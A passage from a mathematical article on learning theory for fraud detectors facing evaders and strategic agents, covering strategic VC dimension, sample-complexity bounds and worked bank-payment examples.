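examples. The class with the holes has no such $k_p$. Whether the classes of neural networks that people actually use behave more like the thresholds or more like the holes was an open question in 2019, and the 2026 proofs don't answer it. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes among adversarially trained networks reduce overfitting.

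A more serious limitation is that the guarantee is relative to the best robust error in the class, which may be very high. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example where the class contains every possible detector and the evader can reach every vector. Any detector that flags some vectors and passes others is then always wrong, so the learner need only choose between flagging everything and passing everything. In the realizable case, one example is enough to decide. Without the evader, this class is impossible to learn on an infinite set of vectors, so evasion makes learning much easier here. But on the card data, the best choice would be to pass everything.

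The ordinary and robust sample complexities are equal only in the worst case over distributions. For a particular distribution, learning to detect an evader can still take more examples than ordinary learning. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using data in which the points with each of two labels form a round, bell-shaped cloud with $n$ features. The number of examples an ordinary learner needs does not grow with $n$. Any learner needs at least on the order of $\sqrt n/\log n$ examples if the evader can change every feature slightly.

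A rule trained on very few examples can do well on such data by adding up many weak clues, most of which point the right way. If an evader shifts every feature a little in the wrong direction, the shifts also add up and can cancel the clues. The learner then needs a more accurate estimate of which features matter.

This is consistent with the 2026 theorems. Linear rules on $n$ features have VC dimension $n+1$, so on the hardest distributions an ordinary learner already needs a number of examples proportional to $n$, which is far more than $\sqrt n$. The two clouds are an unusually easy case for ordinary learning, and the evader makes it harder. A bank whose ordinary detector learned from little data therefore can't assume that a robust one will do the same. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data with yes/no features, and Cullina and colleagues report that only linear rules need extra examples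 there.

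## The case that strategic behaviour makes learning harder

Both fraudsters and honest people respond to a detector. If a bank keeps blocking large payments, an honest customer buying a sofa will pay in two instalments. Strategic classification is the study of learning when both groups react this way. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out its standard model in *Strategic Classification* (2016). Typical examples are loan and university applications, where nearly every applicant wants to be accepted and many can look better on paper without becoming better borrowers or students.

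For the bank, the answer everyone wants is a pass. Let $N(x)$ contain $x$ itself and every vector that costs the agent no more to reach than a pass is worth. An agent at $x$ ends up with a pass if the detector passes at least one vector in $N(x)$, and with a flag only if it flags them all. So a detector $h$ has the same effect on starting vectors as a different rule,

$$h^N(x)=\min_{z\in N(x)}h(z),$$

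since a flag is 1 and a pass is 0. These rules, one for each detector in $H$, make up the induced class $H^N$.

A bank that ignores the difference between $h$ and $h^N$ will choose a bad detector. Suppose every fraud in its sample is for 380 euros or more, every legitimate payment is for less, and anyone can change an amount by up to 50 euros. Ordinary ERM may well choose "flag 380 or more", which makes no errors on the sample. Once fraudsters shrink their payments, this rule works like "flag 430 or more" and misses every fraud from 380 to 429 euros. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) credits Zhang and Conitzer's *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (2021) with showing that ERM fails even in simple cases that would be easy without gaming. Their remedy is to work out how each agent in the sample would respond to each candidate detector, and to count errors after that response. Here that leads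 to "flag 330 or more", which works like "flag 380 or more" once people respond, although honest customers paying between 330 and 379 euros have to shrink their payments to avoid being flagged.

### The strategic VC dimension

Sundaram and colleagues describe each agent by a pair $(x,r)$, where $r$ is the value the agent places on a pass and is negative if the agent wants a flag. Agents can differ in which outcome they want. When a rule decides who gets a Covid test, for example, people without sick leave may prefer to avoid one. The strategic VC dimension $D$ is the largest number of such pairs on which the detectors in $H$ can produce every pattern of final outcomes.

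The strategic loss of a detector is just the ordinary error of a rule that takes $(x,r)$ as its input and returns the outcome after the agent has responded. The classical theory applies to these rules directly. If the bank runs ERM on the errors after the response, it needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples.

The same dimension also gives a lower bound, and this one holds for learners that output votes as well as for proper ones. Take $D$ agents that the class shatters, make them all equally likely, and flip a coin for each to decide whether that agent is honest. However the coins land, some detector in the class gets every agent right, so the problem is realizable. But the coin for one agent carries no information about the others. A bank with $D/2$ examples has seen at most half the agents, and whatever detector it deploys will be wrong about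 half of the rest on average, so its expected error is at least 1/4. To bring in ε, put nearly all the probability on a single agent and spread a few ε over the others, so that most examples are useless. (The argument needs honest and dishonest agents to respond in the same way, which is why it doesn't apply to worst-case evaders.)

If nobody cares about the outcome, $D$ is the ordinary VC dimension. If the only possible values are $r$ and $-r$, Sundaram and colleagues prove that $D$ equals the adversarial VC dimension that Cullina and colleagues defined for evaders. Allowing more values can make $D$ much larger, even when everyone wants to pass.

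Suppose there are $s$ agents and that agent $i$ values a pass at $i$ euros. For each subset $S$ of the agents there is a vector $v_S$, which costs agent $i$ $\,i$ euros to reach if $i$ belongs to $S$ and $i+1$ euros otherwise. Each detector passes just one of these vectors. If it passes $v_S$, the members of $S$ can just afford to move there and everyone else is one euro short. All $2^s$ patterns of passing and failing agents occur, so $D$ is at least $s$, while the ordinary VC dimension is 1 because no detector passes two vectors.

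Now let all the agents value a pass at the same whole number of euros, say 5. Agents 1 to 4 can afford every $v_S$, and agents 6 and above can afford none. Only agent 5's outcome depends on the detector. In this example, all the extra complexity comes from differences in how much the agents value a pass.

### Up to log k times as many examples

Even when all agents value passing the detector equally, their ability to change their features can make a hypothesis class harder to learn. Cohen and colleagues quantify this effect when each agent can move to at most $k$ other feature vectors. Their construction uses binary codes and can be written out in full for $k=4$.

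Agents start at one of two vectors, A or B. An agent at A can move to A1, A2, A3 or A4, and an agent at B can move to B1, B2, B3 or B4. Four detectors, numbered 1 to 4, each have a different two-digit code. The first digit of detector 1's code determines whether it passes A1, and the second determines whether it passes B1. The other detectors follow the same rule with their own numbers. Each detector flags every other vector, including A and B.

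| Detector | Code | Vectors it passes | Agent at A gets | Agent at B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | None | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 01 | B2 | Flag | Pass |
| 3 | 10 | A3 | Pass | Flag |
| 4 | 11 | A4 and B4 | Pass | Pass |

If nobody moves, the class has VC dimension 1. No detector passes two vectors with different numbers. If two vectors have the same number, only one detector can pass either of them, so there is at most one pattern besides "flag both". Once the agents move, an agent at A gets through if any of the four A-vectors passes, whatever its number. The last two columns then contain all four patterns, so the class shatters A and B.

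With larger $k$, the same idea uses $k$ detectors and $\log_2 k$ starting vectors, one for each digit of the code. An agent who can reach 1,024 vectors allows codes of ten digits, and the dimension rises from 1 to 10. Putting $d$ independent copies side by side gives a class with VC dimension $d$ and strategic VC dimension at least $d\log_2 k$. By the lower bound above, every learner then needs at least on the order of

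$$\frac{d\log k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples in the realizable case, and the same with $\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic case. A vote doesn't rescue the bank here. In the table, for instance, no vector passes under more than one detector, so a majority vote among the four would simply flag everything.

Movement can't make learning much harder than this while $k$ is finite. An agent's outcome depends only on how the detector treats its own vector and the $k$ others it can reach. The counting argument that limited the adversarial VC dimension for small reachable sets therefore applies here too, with $k+1$ vectors per agent, so $D$ is at most of order $d\log k$. This matches the construction up to a constant. Cohen and colleagues state a slightly larger bound, of order $d\log(kd)$, because they use a rougher form of Sauer's lemma. For $d=1$ and $k=1{,}024$, the counting argument gives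 a limit of 15 agents, compared with the 10 in the construction.

The factor $\log k$ is a worst case over classes, and it doesn't arise for threshold rules on the amount of a payment. If everyone can change an amount by 50 euros, each threshold becomes another threshold 50 euros higher, so the dimension stays at 1.

### When agents can reach infinitely many vectors

With continuous features, $k$ is infinite and the upper bound disappears. The codes can then be arbitrarily long, so a class of VC dimension 1 can have an induced class of infinite VC dimension, which no finite number of examples is enough to learn. Lechner and Urner (2022) report in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* that Zhang and Conitzer had already found classes that become unlearnable in this way. In these examples, though, the rules for who can move where are chosen arbitrarily, and it seems reasonable to hope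 that real movement is less arbitrary.

Sundaram and colleagues show that ordinary geometry isn't enough to guarantee this. They take linear rules in the plane, which have VC dimension 3, and let each agent measure distance differently. In an example with two agents, both start at the centre of a circle of radius 1, and four points on the circle represent the subsets of the agents: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. The first agent can reach everything inside a parallelogram whose corners are the "only the first" and "both" points and the points directly opposite them. The second agent's parallelogram is built the same way from the "only the second" and "both" points.

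The bank picks a straight line that cuts off a thin slice of the circle around one marked point, and accepts only points in that slice. At the point labelled "only the first", the first agent's parallelogram has a corner in the slice and the second agent's doesn't come near it. At "both", each agent has a corner to move to, and at "neither", no agent does. The point labelled "only the second" works like the first with the agents swapped, so the bank can produce all four patterns. The same construction works for any number $s$ of agents with $2^s$ marked points, so the strategic VC dimension is infinite.

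The agents in this construction have very peculiar abilities. With 20 agents, each one's polygon has about a million corners, and the polygons differ only in which of the million directions cost each agent slightly less. If only such differences between agents made learning harder, the difficulty would disappear once every agent faced the same simple cost. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for a learnable class that becomes unlearnable when the cost is an ordinary distance, found none, and conjectured that none exists.

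Filmus and colleagues found one the following year, and it lives on the real line. Everyone can move up to 1/3 in either direction. For each subset $S$ of the numbers 1 to $s$, let

$$t_S=\sum_{j\in S}10^{-j},$$

and let the detector $f_S$ pass only the points $i+t_S$ for $i$ in $S$. For example, $S=\{1,3\}$ gives $t_S=0.101$, so the detector passes 1.101 and 3.101 and flags every other number.

The agents sit at $1\tfrac13$, $2\tfrac13$, $3\tfrac13$ and so on. The agent at $1\tfrac13$ can reach anything from 1 to $1\tfrac23$, which includes 1.101, so it gets a pass. The agent at $2\tfrac13$ can reach anything from 2 to $2\tfrac23$, but this detector passes nothing there. The agent at $3\tfrac13$ gets a pass by moving to 3.101. In general, $t_S$ lies between 0 and 0.112, so agent $i$ can always reach $i+t_S$ but never the corresponding point for another agent. The agents who get a pass are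 therefore exactly those in $S$. Since $S$ could be any subset, the induced class shatters all $s$ agents.

Without movement, the class has VC dimension 1 for the same reason as the class in the table. The digits after the decimal point identify $S$, so no two detectors pass the same point. These digits replace the detector's number, and they can identify infinitely many detectors because an interval contains infinitely many points.

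Filmus and colleagues get a single class with infinite strategic VC dimension by placing a copy of the construction for every $s$ along the line, without overlaps. A slightly modified copy works for all movement distances between some length and twice that length, so they include copies at a sequence of scales that covers every distance. The finished class has VC dimension 1 if nobody can move, but is impossible to learn if everyone can move by any fixed distance, however tiny. This disproves Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's conjecture. Filmus and colleagues note that the same coding idea is behind Montasser and colleagues' class with the holes. Votes can learn that class, though proper learners cannot, but even votes fail on this one.

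The construction relies on infinite precision, but payments come in cents. Someone who can change an amount by up to 50 euros in either direction can reach 10,000 other amounts, and the counting argument for finite $k$ then limits the strategic VC dimension to 19 times the ordinary one. Even an agent who can reach all $2^{30}$ vectors that 30 yes/no features allow can't increase it more than 37-fold. The number of examples needed therefore stays finite on real data, but these factors are large enough that a bank would want to know when it can expect to avoid them.

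### Costs that reduce everything to one number

Hardt and colleagues work with *separable* costs, which have the form

$$c(z;x)=\max\{c_2(z)-c_1(x),\,0\}.$$

We can think of $c_2(z)$ as the price of looking like $z$, and of $c_1(x)$ as a credit that an agent at $x$ starts with. An agent who values a pass at $r>0$ can afford every vector whose price is at most $c_1(x)+r$. Now let $t_h$ be the lowest price among the vectors that a detector $h$ passes. The agent gets a pass exactly when

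$$c_1(x)+r\ge t_h .$$

However complicated the detector is, its effect is a threshold on a single number, so the induced class has dimension at most 1. If $H$ contains every possible detector on 30 yes/no features, the dimension drops from over a billion to 1.

Sundaram and colleagues extend this to populations in which some agents want to be flagged. Among any three agents, at least two want the same outcome, and one of those two can make every move the other can. The less able agent therefore can't succeed where the more able one fails, so the class can't shatter three agents and $D$ is at most 2. The result requires that no agent is indifferent to the outcome, because indifferent agents never move and the bank has to classify them where they are. Combined with the sample bound, this limit on $D$ gives a learnability result of Hardt and colleagues as a special case.

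Separable costs are a strong assumption. Staying put is free, so $c_2(x)\le c_1(x)$ for every $x$. If moving from $x$ to $z$ costs something, then $c_2(z)>c_1(x)$, and it follows that

$$c_1(z)\ge c_2(z)>c_1(x)\ge c_2(x),$$

which makes the move back from $z$ to $x$ free. For any two vectors, then, at least one direction of travel must cost nothing. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of a student who averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature. It would take this student some effort to appear as someone with the grades the other way round, and the same is true in reverse, but separable costs don't allow both.

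### Linear rules when distance is the same for everyone

The polygon construction fails if all agents measure distance the same way. Sundaram and colleagues prove that linear rules on $n$ features then have strategic VC dimension at most $n+1$, no larger than the ordinary one, even if agents differ in how much they value a pass. The cost of a move may be any seminorm of the change in features, a measure of length that can be zero in some directions. Each independent direction in which movement has zero cost lowers the dimension by one, as it does for evaders.

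As in the proof for evaders, we can scale the weights so that changing an agent's score $w\cdot x_i$ by one unit costs at least one unit. Movement then only shifts each agent's cut-off. If the rule flags scores above $b$, an agent who values a pass at $r_i$ ends up with a flag exactly when

$$w\cdot x_i-b-r_i>0.$$

A linear rule has only $n+1$ adjustable numbers, so for any $n+2$ agents there are multipliers $u_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i u_i(w\cdot x_i-b)=0$ for every $w$ and $b$. The sum of the left-hand sides above, weighted by the $u_i$, is therefore $-\sum_i u_ir_i$ for every rule. We can flip every multiplier's sign if necessary, so that this constant is negative or, if it is zero, at least one $u_i$ is positive. If a rule flagged exactly the agents with $u_i>0$, every term in the weighted sum would be at least zero. The sum would then be positive if any multiplier is positive, and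 at least zero if none is. Both contradict the choice of signs. No linear rule produces this pattern, so the class can't shatter $n+2$ agents.

If everyone values a pass equally and the cost is ordinary straight-line distance, the induced class is identical to the original one. The bank only has to tighten its cut-off by the distance people can move, as in the example with 330 and 380 euros. (Computing the best linear rule can still be very hard, which is a separate matter from how many examples it takes.)

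### Detectors and costs with a simple description

Linear rules are a small family, and banks use decision trees and neural networks too. Filmus and colleagues prove that learning remains possible for these and many other classes, provided that one formula describes all the detectors and another describes which vectors are within reach. The formulas may use real constants, addition, multiplication, the exponential function, comparisons, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "there is a number such that" and "for every number". They can also express logarithms, since $y=\log x$ means the same as $x=\exp y$.

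The condition works because an agent's response fits the same language. After the response, an agent at $x$ gets a pass if and only if

$$\text{there is a } z \text{ such that } z\in N(x)\ \text{ and }\ h(z)=0 .$$

So if formulas of this kind describe $H$ and $N$, one also describes the induced class, with no additional parameters. Filmus and colleagues then apply a theorem from model theory, the branch of logic that studies what formulas can define. If the detectors have $q$ adjustable parameters, the induced class produces at most $Cm^q$ patterns on $m$ agents, for some constant $C$. In the realizable case, ERM therefore needs only on the order of

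$$\frac{q\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)+K}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, where $K$ depends on the class and the reachable sets but not on ε or δ.

The theorem covers polynomial rules, decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of any fixed architecture with the usual activation functions. For example, a tree with three levels of linear tests on two features has seven tests with three coefficients each, so $q=21$. The reachable sets can be defined by any of the common distances and can differ between agents. In one of Filmus and colleagues' examples, the rules are linear in the plane and an agent's second feature, which could represent wealth, determines how far it can move. These differences are harmless because a short formula describes them, whereas the polygons in Sundaram and colleagues' construction need longer formulas as the number of agents grows.

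The class on the real line fails the condition for a similar reason. A fixed formula of this kind limits how many separate points and intervals a detector can pass, whatever its parameter values, but the detectors $f_S$ have no such limit.

A short description doesn't guarantee a finite strategic VC dimension, though. Filmus and colleagues give a second example in which a detector has only one parameter, a whole number $a$. For each whole number $y$ other than 0, the detector passes only the point a distance $\{\sqrt2\,a\,y\}$ above $y$, where curly brackets denote the fractional part. No two of these detectors pass the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. But as $a$ varies, the fractional parts spread so thoroughly over the range from 0 to 1 that, for any subset of suitably placed agents, some $a$ puts a passing point within reach of every agent in the subset and none of the others. The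 strategic VC dimension is therefore infinite again. This happens because the fractional part lets a formula single out the whole numbers and so repeat a pattern forever.

Periodic movement causes the same difficulty. A thief who can shift a payment to roughly the same hour of any other day, with no limit on the date, has a reachable set of infinitely many separate intervals, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does apply if the payment has to fall within the next year, because there are then only about 365 intervals.

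The theorem is less helpful for planning how much data to collect, because nobody knows the size of $K$. The proof relies on a result about the exponential function that gives no explicit bound. Filmus and colleagues obtain explicit bounds in more restricted cases. If the formulas consist only of polynomial equations and inequalities, the strategic VC dimension is at most of order $q^2n\log M$, where $n$ is the number of features and $M$ measures the number and degree of the polynomials. For a network with a million weights, $q^2$ alone is a trillion. These results are valuable because they show that a finite sample is enough, but they leave plenty of room for better bounds.

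### Complexity can fall as well as rise

Movement can make a class simpler under separable costs, and Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld find that this can also happen with ordinary distances. In the extreme case, the dimension falls from infinity to 0. Suppose amounts are on a continuous scale and the class contains every detector that passes all multiples of 10 euros, however it treats other amounts. The ordinary VC dimension is infinite. But if everyone can change an amount by up to 5 euros, everyone can reach a multiple of 10. All the detectors then pass everybody, so there is nothing to learn, and none of them stops fraud.

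For most practical classes the dimension doesn't fall. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that movement can't lower a finite VC dimension if the class is closed under scaling, meaning that stretching the inputs of any detector gives another detector in the class. Polynomial rules and most neural networks have this property. Roughly speaking, we can stretch a set of points that the class shatters until the distance people can move is negligible. The dimension may still rise, but in some classes not by much. If the inputs that a detector lets through form a polytope (a flat-sided solid) with at most $v$ corners in $n$ dimensions, the best known bound on the dimension is of order $vn^2\log v$ both with and without movement.

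What movement does take away is fine detail. Let $\alpha$ be the distance that people can move, and suppose the detector passes a disc of radius $R$. Anyone within $\alpha$ of the disc can get in, so in effect the bank passes a disc of radius $R+\alpha$. In terms of curvature, which is $\kappa=1/R$ for a circle, the boundary changes from $\kappa$ to

$$\frac{1}{R+\alpha}=\frac{\kappa}{1+\alpha\kappa}.$$

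Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that this formula holds for any smooth boundary, wherever other parts of the boundary don't interfere. Where the boundary bulges out from the passing region, its curvature after the response is always below $1/\alpha$, so sharp corners become round. Flagged regions shrink, and a flagged disc of radius $\alpha$ or less disappears. A bank can't pass only the people inside a disc of radius $0.9\alpha$, because passing even one point lets in everyone within $\alpha$ of it. A neural network can approximate practically any boundary, but these limits still apply after people respond.

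Strategic behaviour can ruin a detector that would otherwise be perfect. Suppose a third of payments are legitimate and for exactly 400 euros, a third are frauds at 399, and a third are frauds at 401. If nobody changes their amount, the bank can tell them all apart. But if everyone can change their amount by up to 50 euros, any amount that the 400-euro customers can reach is also within reach of the fraudsters at 399 or those at 401. Any rule that lets the honest payments through therefore lets through at least as many frauds, so the bank can't do better than flag everything, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct distributions like this in any number of dimensions.

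Lost detail also limits improper learners. In ordinary realizable learning, a majority vote among classifiers removes the extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ that ERM can need. Here the vote would have to be among the detectors' *outcomes* after people move, and the bank may have no detector that produces the result. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and three detectors pass only the points 1, 2.5 and 100, respectively. After people move, the detectors pass everyone from 0 to 2, from 1.5 to 3.5 and from 99 to 101. A majority vote passes only people from 1.5 to 2. No detector can produce a range that narrow, because accepting even one point lets through everyone within 1 of it.

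Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also took random polynomial detectors of degree 1 to 10 and found the lowest degree that describes each boundary well after people move in response. Short moves made little difference. Longer moves raised the degree by creating sharp kinks where two parts of the boundary run into each other. When the moves were very long, the degree still rose for simple detectors but fell for complicated ones, because movement wiped out most of their original boundary.

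### Discouraging people from moving

In all the negative results, an honest customer's move counts as harmless if it ends in a pass. The bank could instead try to choose detectors that give nobody a reason to move, which Zhang and Conitzer call incentive-compatible. For such a detector, $h^N$ equals $h$, so the class induced by such detectors is a subset of the original class and its dimension can't be larger.

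Requiring a detector to give nobody a reason to move can leave very few detectors to choose from. Lechner and Urner illustrate this with agents who sit at whole numbers and can move up or down by one. If a bank flags one number and passes a number next to it, the agent at the flagged number will move. Only "pass everything" and "flag everything" give nobody a reason to move. A bank whose customers can all change their payments by one euro would therefore have to choose between those two. It would need hardly any data to do so, but neither detector would be much use.

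Lechner and Urner propose a compromise. They let the bank use any detector but, in addition to the ordinary errors, count an error whenever the detector flags an agent who could move to a vector that passes. This changes nothing for a thief, who would make that move and get through. For an honest customer, the bank makes an error whenever the detector flags the original payment, whether or not the customer could change it to pass. The loss is therefore the same as when only attacks move and legitimate payments stay where they are.

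With this loss, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, including those that movement makes unlearnable under the usual strategic loss. Lechner and Urner prove this by adapting Montasser and colleagues' 2019 method for evaders. As with evaders, the learner may have to output a vote among several classifiers. The 2026 leave-one-out argument still works when only attacks can change, so it improves their bound to the ordinary number of examples, up to a constant. Under the 380-euro rule, the honest customer who cuts a payment from 400 euros to 379 now counts as an error by the bank.

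## Who responds to the detector: attackers alone or legitimate users too

Two of the results so far seem to contradict each other, but they make different assumptions about who can move. Hanneke and Shaeiri let only attackers move, and prove that this raises the number of examples by at most a constant factor. Cohen and colleagues let legitimate users move too, and prove that every learner then sometimes needs about $\log k$ times as many examples, where $k$ is the number of other vectors within an agent's reach. Both results assume that nobody has altered the training data and that the bank knows who can move where, and both let the learner output a vote.

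### Every reachable vector, or just one of them

In all the models with a starting vector, a detector $h$ misses an attack that starts at $x$ when

$$\exists z\in N(x):\ h(z)=0,$$

where ∃ means "for some" and ∀, below, means "for every". To catch the thief, the bank has to flag every vector within reach. The models disagree only about when a legitimate payment counts as a false alarm:

$$\begin{aligned}
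\text{worst-case evader:}\quad & \exists z\in N(x):\ h(z)=1\\
\text{customer stays put:}\quad & h(x)=1\\
\text{customer adapts:}\quad & \forall z\in N(x):\ h(z)=1
\end{aligned}$$

A customer who adapts is flagged only if the detector flags every vector the customer can reach. Those vectors include $x$, so the customer would also be flagged by staying put. The worst-case evader's loss also counts an error whenever the detector flags $x$. For any given detector, the loss is therefore lowest when customers adapt and highest under the worst-case evader's loss.

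If the four payments in the first table comparing these models are equally likely and the detector flags payments of 380 euros or more, the loss is 3/4 with a worst-case evader, 1/2 if customers don't adapt and 1/4 if they do.

### A thief who counts the cost

Unlike a worst-case evader, a real thief has to pay for a disguise and won't pay more than it is worth. Against a detector that doesn't randomise, this affects only the size of the reachable set. As described earlier, a thief at $x$ who values a pass at $r$ euros stays there if the detector passes $x$, and otherwise moves only to a vector $z$ that passes, and only if the cost $c(z;x)$ is no more than $r$. (A thief who would exactly break even could do either, so we assume the worse case for the bank.) The attack gets through exactly when

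$$\exists z\in N_r(x):\ h(z)=0,\qquad\text{where } N_r(x)=\{z: c(z;x)\le r\}.$$

The bank misses the thief's attack if any vector the thief can afford passes the detector. The same condition applies to a worst-case evader confined to those vectors, although the thief picks the cheapest vector that passes and the evader might pick any of them. Sundaram and colleagues rely on this correspondence when they treat evasion as a special case of their model. Knowing the thief's costs can still help the bank, because a smaller set of affordable vectors may allow a lower loss.

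### What one example tells the bank

Suppose the bank is looking for a detector with no errors on its sample. For each attack in the sample, the detector must flag all $k+1$ vectors the thief could have used. For each legitimate payment by a customer who does not adapt, it must pass one vector, $x$. If the customer does adapt, it must pass at least one of $k+1$ vectors, but the bank does not know which one.

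A majority vote therefore works against thieves but not for customers who adapt. Suppose several detectors each pass only one vector within a customer's reach, and each passes a different one. Every detector lets the customer through, but their majority vote flags every vector the customer can reach. The bagging proof relies on a detector trained on an example being right at that example's witness, the reachable vector where the vote is wrong. This step fails for customers, because a detector can be right about a customer and still flag whichever vector we choose as the witness.

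Cohen and colleagues also study a version in which payments arrive one at a time, and their algorithm shows where the logarithm comes from. The bank sees each original vector before it chooses a detector, and it keeps a weighted collection of ordinary learners. When a thief gets through, every learner that would have passed something within the thief's reach made a mistake at a known vector, so the algorithm corrects the learner there and halves its weight. When the bank turns away a customer, the learners that would have flagged everything within the customer's reach are wrong, but the bank doesn't know at which vector. The algorithm replaces each of these learners with up to $k+1$ copies, gives each copy a different vector as an example that should pass, and divides half of the old weight among them.

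One copy always receives the right corrections. If an ordinary learner makes at most $M$ mistakes, that copy's weight never falls below $(2(k+1))^{-M}$. The total weight falls by at least a quarter with each mistake the bank makes, so after $n$ mistakes

$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^n\ge\left(\frac{1}{2(k+1)}\right)^M,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n\le 4M\ln\big(2(k+1)\big).$$

The logarithm arises because the bank has to guess which vector should pass. If customers don't change their vectors, the bank has nothing to guess and needs only a single ordinary learner (a variation that isn't in the paper). The bank uses the learner to predict whether $x$ should pass. If so, it deploys a detector that passes only $x$, and otherwise one that flags everything. A perfect detector flags $x$ for a thief and passes it for a customer, so the bank errs only when the learner does, at most $M$ times.

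### Where the log k construction breaks

The lower bound for strategic classification needs a set of agents such that, for every way of labeling them honest or thief, some detector in the class classifies them all correctly. If only thieves move, that detector must pass each honest agent's starting vector and flag each thief's. The class must then produce every pattern of flags and passes on the starting vectors, which by the definition of $d$ is possible for at most $d$ of them. So in this case the argument can't give a lower bound above the ordinary one.

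Cohen and colleagues' construction depends on legitimate users responding to the detector. In the version with four detectors, all four flag both starting vectors, A and B. If the agent at A is honest and the one at B is a thief, the detector that passes only A3 is perfect, because the honest agent moves from A to A3 and the thief can't get there. If the honest agent stays at A, all four detectors reject that agent. The detector that flags everything is then at least as good as the others for any mixture of agents starting at A and B, so the bank can choose it without seeing any examples.

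### Bagging when customers stay put

Although this construction failed, another might work. We can rule that out by checking the earlier claim that the bagging proof still holds when only attacks can move. Let $N_1(x)=N(x)$ for attacks and $N_0(x)=\{x\}$ for legitimate payments. Robust ERM now counts an error on an example $(x,y)$ if the rule gives the wrong answer anywhere in $N_y(x)$.

Take the realizable case, and suppose the vote trained without example $i$ fails on that example. If it is an attack, the witness is a reachable vector that the vote passes. If it is a legitimate payment, the witness is the payment's own vector, which the vote flags. In both cases, a rule trained *with* example $i$ is right at the witness, because the witness is one of the vectors that robust ERM checks. The rest of the proof doesn't use the reachable sets, so the limit of $60d$ leave-one-out failures still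 holds, and with it the sample complexity of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The published theorem for the agnostic case applies directly if every payment carries a tag that records whether it is an attack. A vector with the attack tag can reach every vector in $N(x)$ with the same tag, and a vector with the legitimate tag can reach only itself. The theorem allows any reachable sets, so it covers these. The detectors don't use the tags, so the VC dimension remains $d$. The learner's output depends only on the detectors' outputs, so it doesn't depend on the tags either, and the bank can use it on new payments whose tags it doesn't know. The number of examples is therefore of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

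A tag can also record how much each thief values a pass. In Sundaram and colleagues' example, differences in these values raised the strategic VC dimension without limit. If only thieves move, they don't affect the bound, but the bank has to know the values for the attacks in its sample. Filmus and colleagues' class on the real line has an ordinary VC dimension of 1 but is impossible to learn when everyone can move a fixed distance. If only thieves move, about $1/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to learn it in the realizable case, ignoring constants and the $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

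The bank still has to accept a vote among several rules, because every proper learner fails on the class with the holes even when only thieves adapt. A logarithm of $k$ can therefore appear in both theories, but for different reasons. If only thieves adapt, it affects only banks that insist on a single rule, and Montasser's vote removes it, but if customers adapt too, no learner can always avoid it.

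### When some customers adapt

Some real customers probably adapt to the detector and others don't. Someone whose payment for a sofa is flagged may well try again with two smaller payments, while someone flagged at a petrol station may just use another card. The bank can always train the detector as if no customers adapt. If some do, its loss can only be lower than the theorem's bound.

The drawback is that this gives the bank a weaker benchmark. Let ρ be the share of all payments that come from legitimate users who adapt. Ignoring their adaptation raises the measured loss of any detector by at most ρ, so the bank's loss is within $\rho+\varepsilon$ of the best it could have achieved. That may be too much when attacks are rare. If 1% of payments come from customers who adapt, ρ alone is nearly six times the fraud rate in the card data. The actual difference may be much smaller, since it includes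 only payments that the best detector would flag at first but pass after the customer changes them.

If the bank wants a detector whose error is within ε of the best possible, the number of examples it needs can again include the logarithm even if only a few customers adapt. The lower bound for strategic classification requires the agents the bank is unsure about to have a total probability of only a few ε, so the share of customers who adapt can be that small.

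### When some attackers don't adapt

The models with starting vectors can easily include fixed attackers, because a fixed attacker's reachable set contains only $x$. The tags can also record that an attacker is fixed, so learning to detect a mixture of fixed attackers and evaders takes no more examples than either group alone, up to a constant.

The payoff-based game is more delicate. Roussillon and Loiseau subtract the benefit of catching fixed attackers from the false-alarm cost, but as noted earlier, their proof fails where the net cost is negative. Let $p_0$, $p_f$ and $p_s$ be the shares of payments that come from legitimate users, fixed attackers and best-responding attackers. Fixed attackers follow a distribution $P_f$, and the bank saves $u(x)$ when it flags one of them at $x$. The net cost of always flagging $x$ is then

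$$w(x)=p_0\,C_{\text{fa}}(x)P_0(x)-p_f\,u(x)P_f(x).$$

The remedy is to flag the vectors where $w(x)$ is negative every time. More flags never help a best-responding attacker, and at these vectors they save the bank money on balance. Everywhere else the old argument still applies. For some allowances $G$, the best detector is therefore

$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w(x)<0,\\ \pi_G(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

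In the three-vector example, suppose a quarter of the attacks now come from thieves who always use $x_1$ out of habit and gain 10 if they get through. Always flagging $x_1$ adds 0.16 to the loss through false alarms and removes 0.5, so $w(x_1)=-0.34$. The best detector always flags $x_1$, flags $x_2$ half the time and never flags $x_3$, for a loss of 1.005. The best detector of the old form $\pi_G$ has a loss of 1.105. It flags $x_1$ only 80% of the time, and even that requires flagging $x_2$ two-thirds of the time.

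The bank still has to learn the set where $w(x)$ is negative, which could be any subset of $V$. The pseudo-dimension is therefore $|V|$ again, and facing best-responding attackers no longer gives the bank an advantage. If fixed attackers are rare, the bank may prefer to ignore them. It then loses at most $p_f$ times the largest value of $u$.

A compromise is to use a rule from a class of VC dimension $d$ to choose which vectors are always flagged. Let $T$ be the number of best-responding types (earlier called $k$, but here $k$ counts reachable vectors). The detector's probability of flagging $x$ is below a cut-off if the rule passes $x$ and each $G_i$ is large enough. Counting patterns for the two conditions together gives a pseudo-dimension of order $d+T$. The bank then gets close to the best detector of this form, though a detector of another form may be better. The bank also has to know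 which attacks in its sample came from fixed attackers, because only their features are a guide to future attacks.

### Randomised detectors

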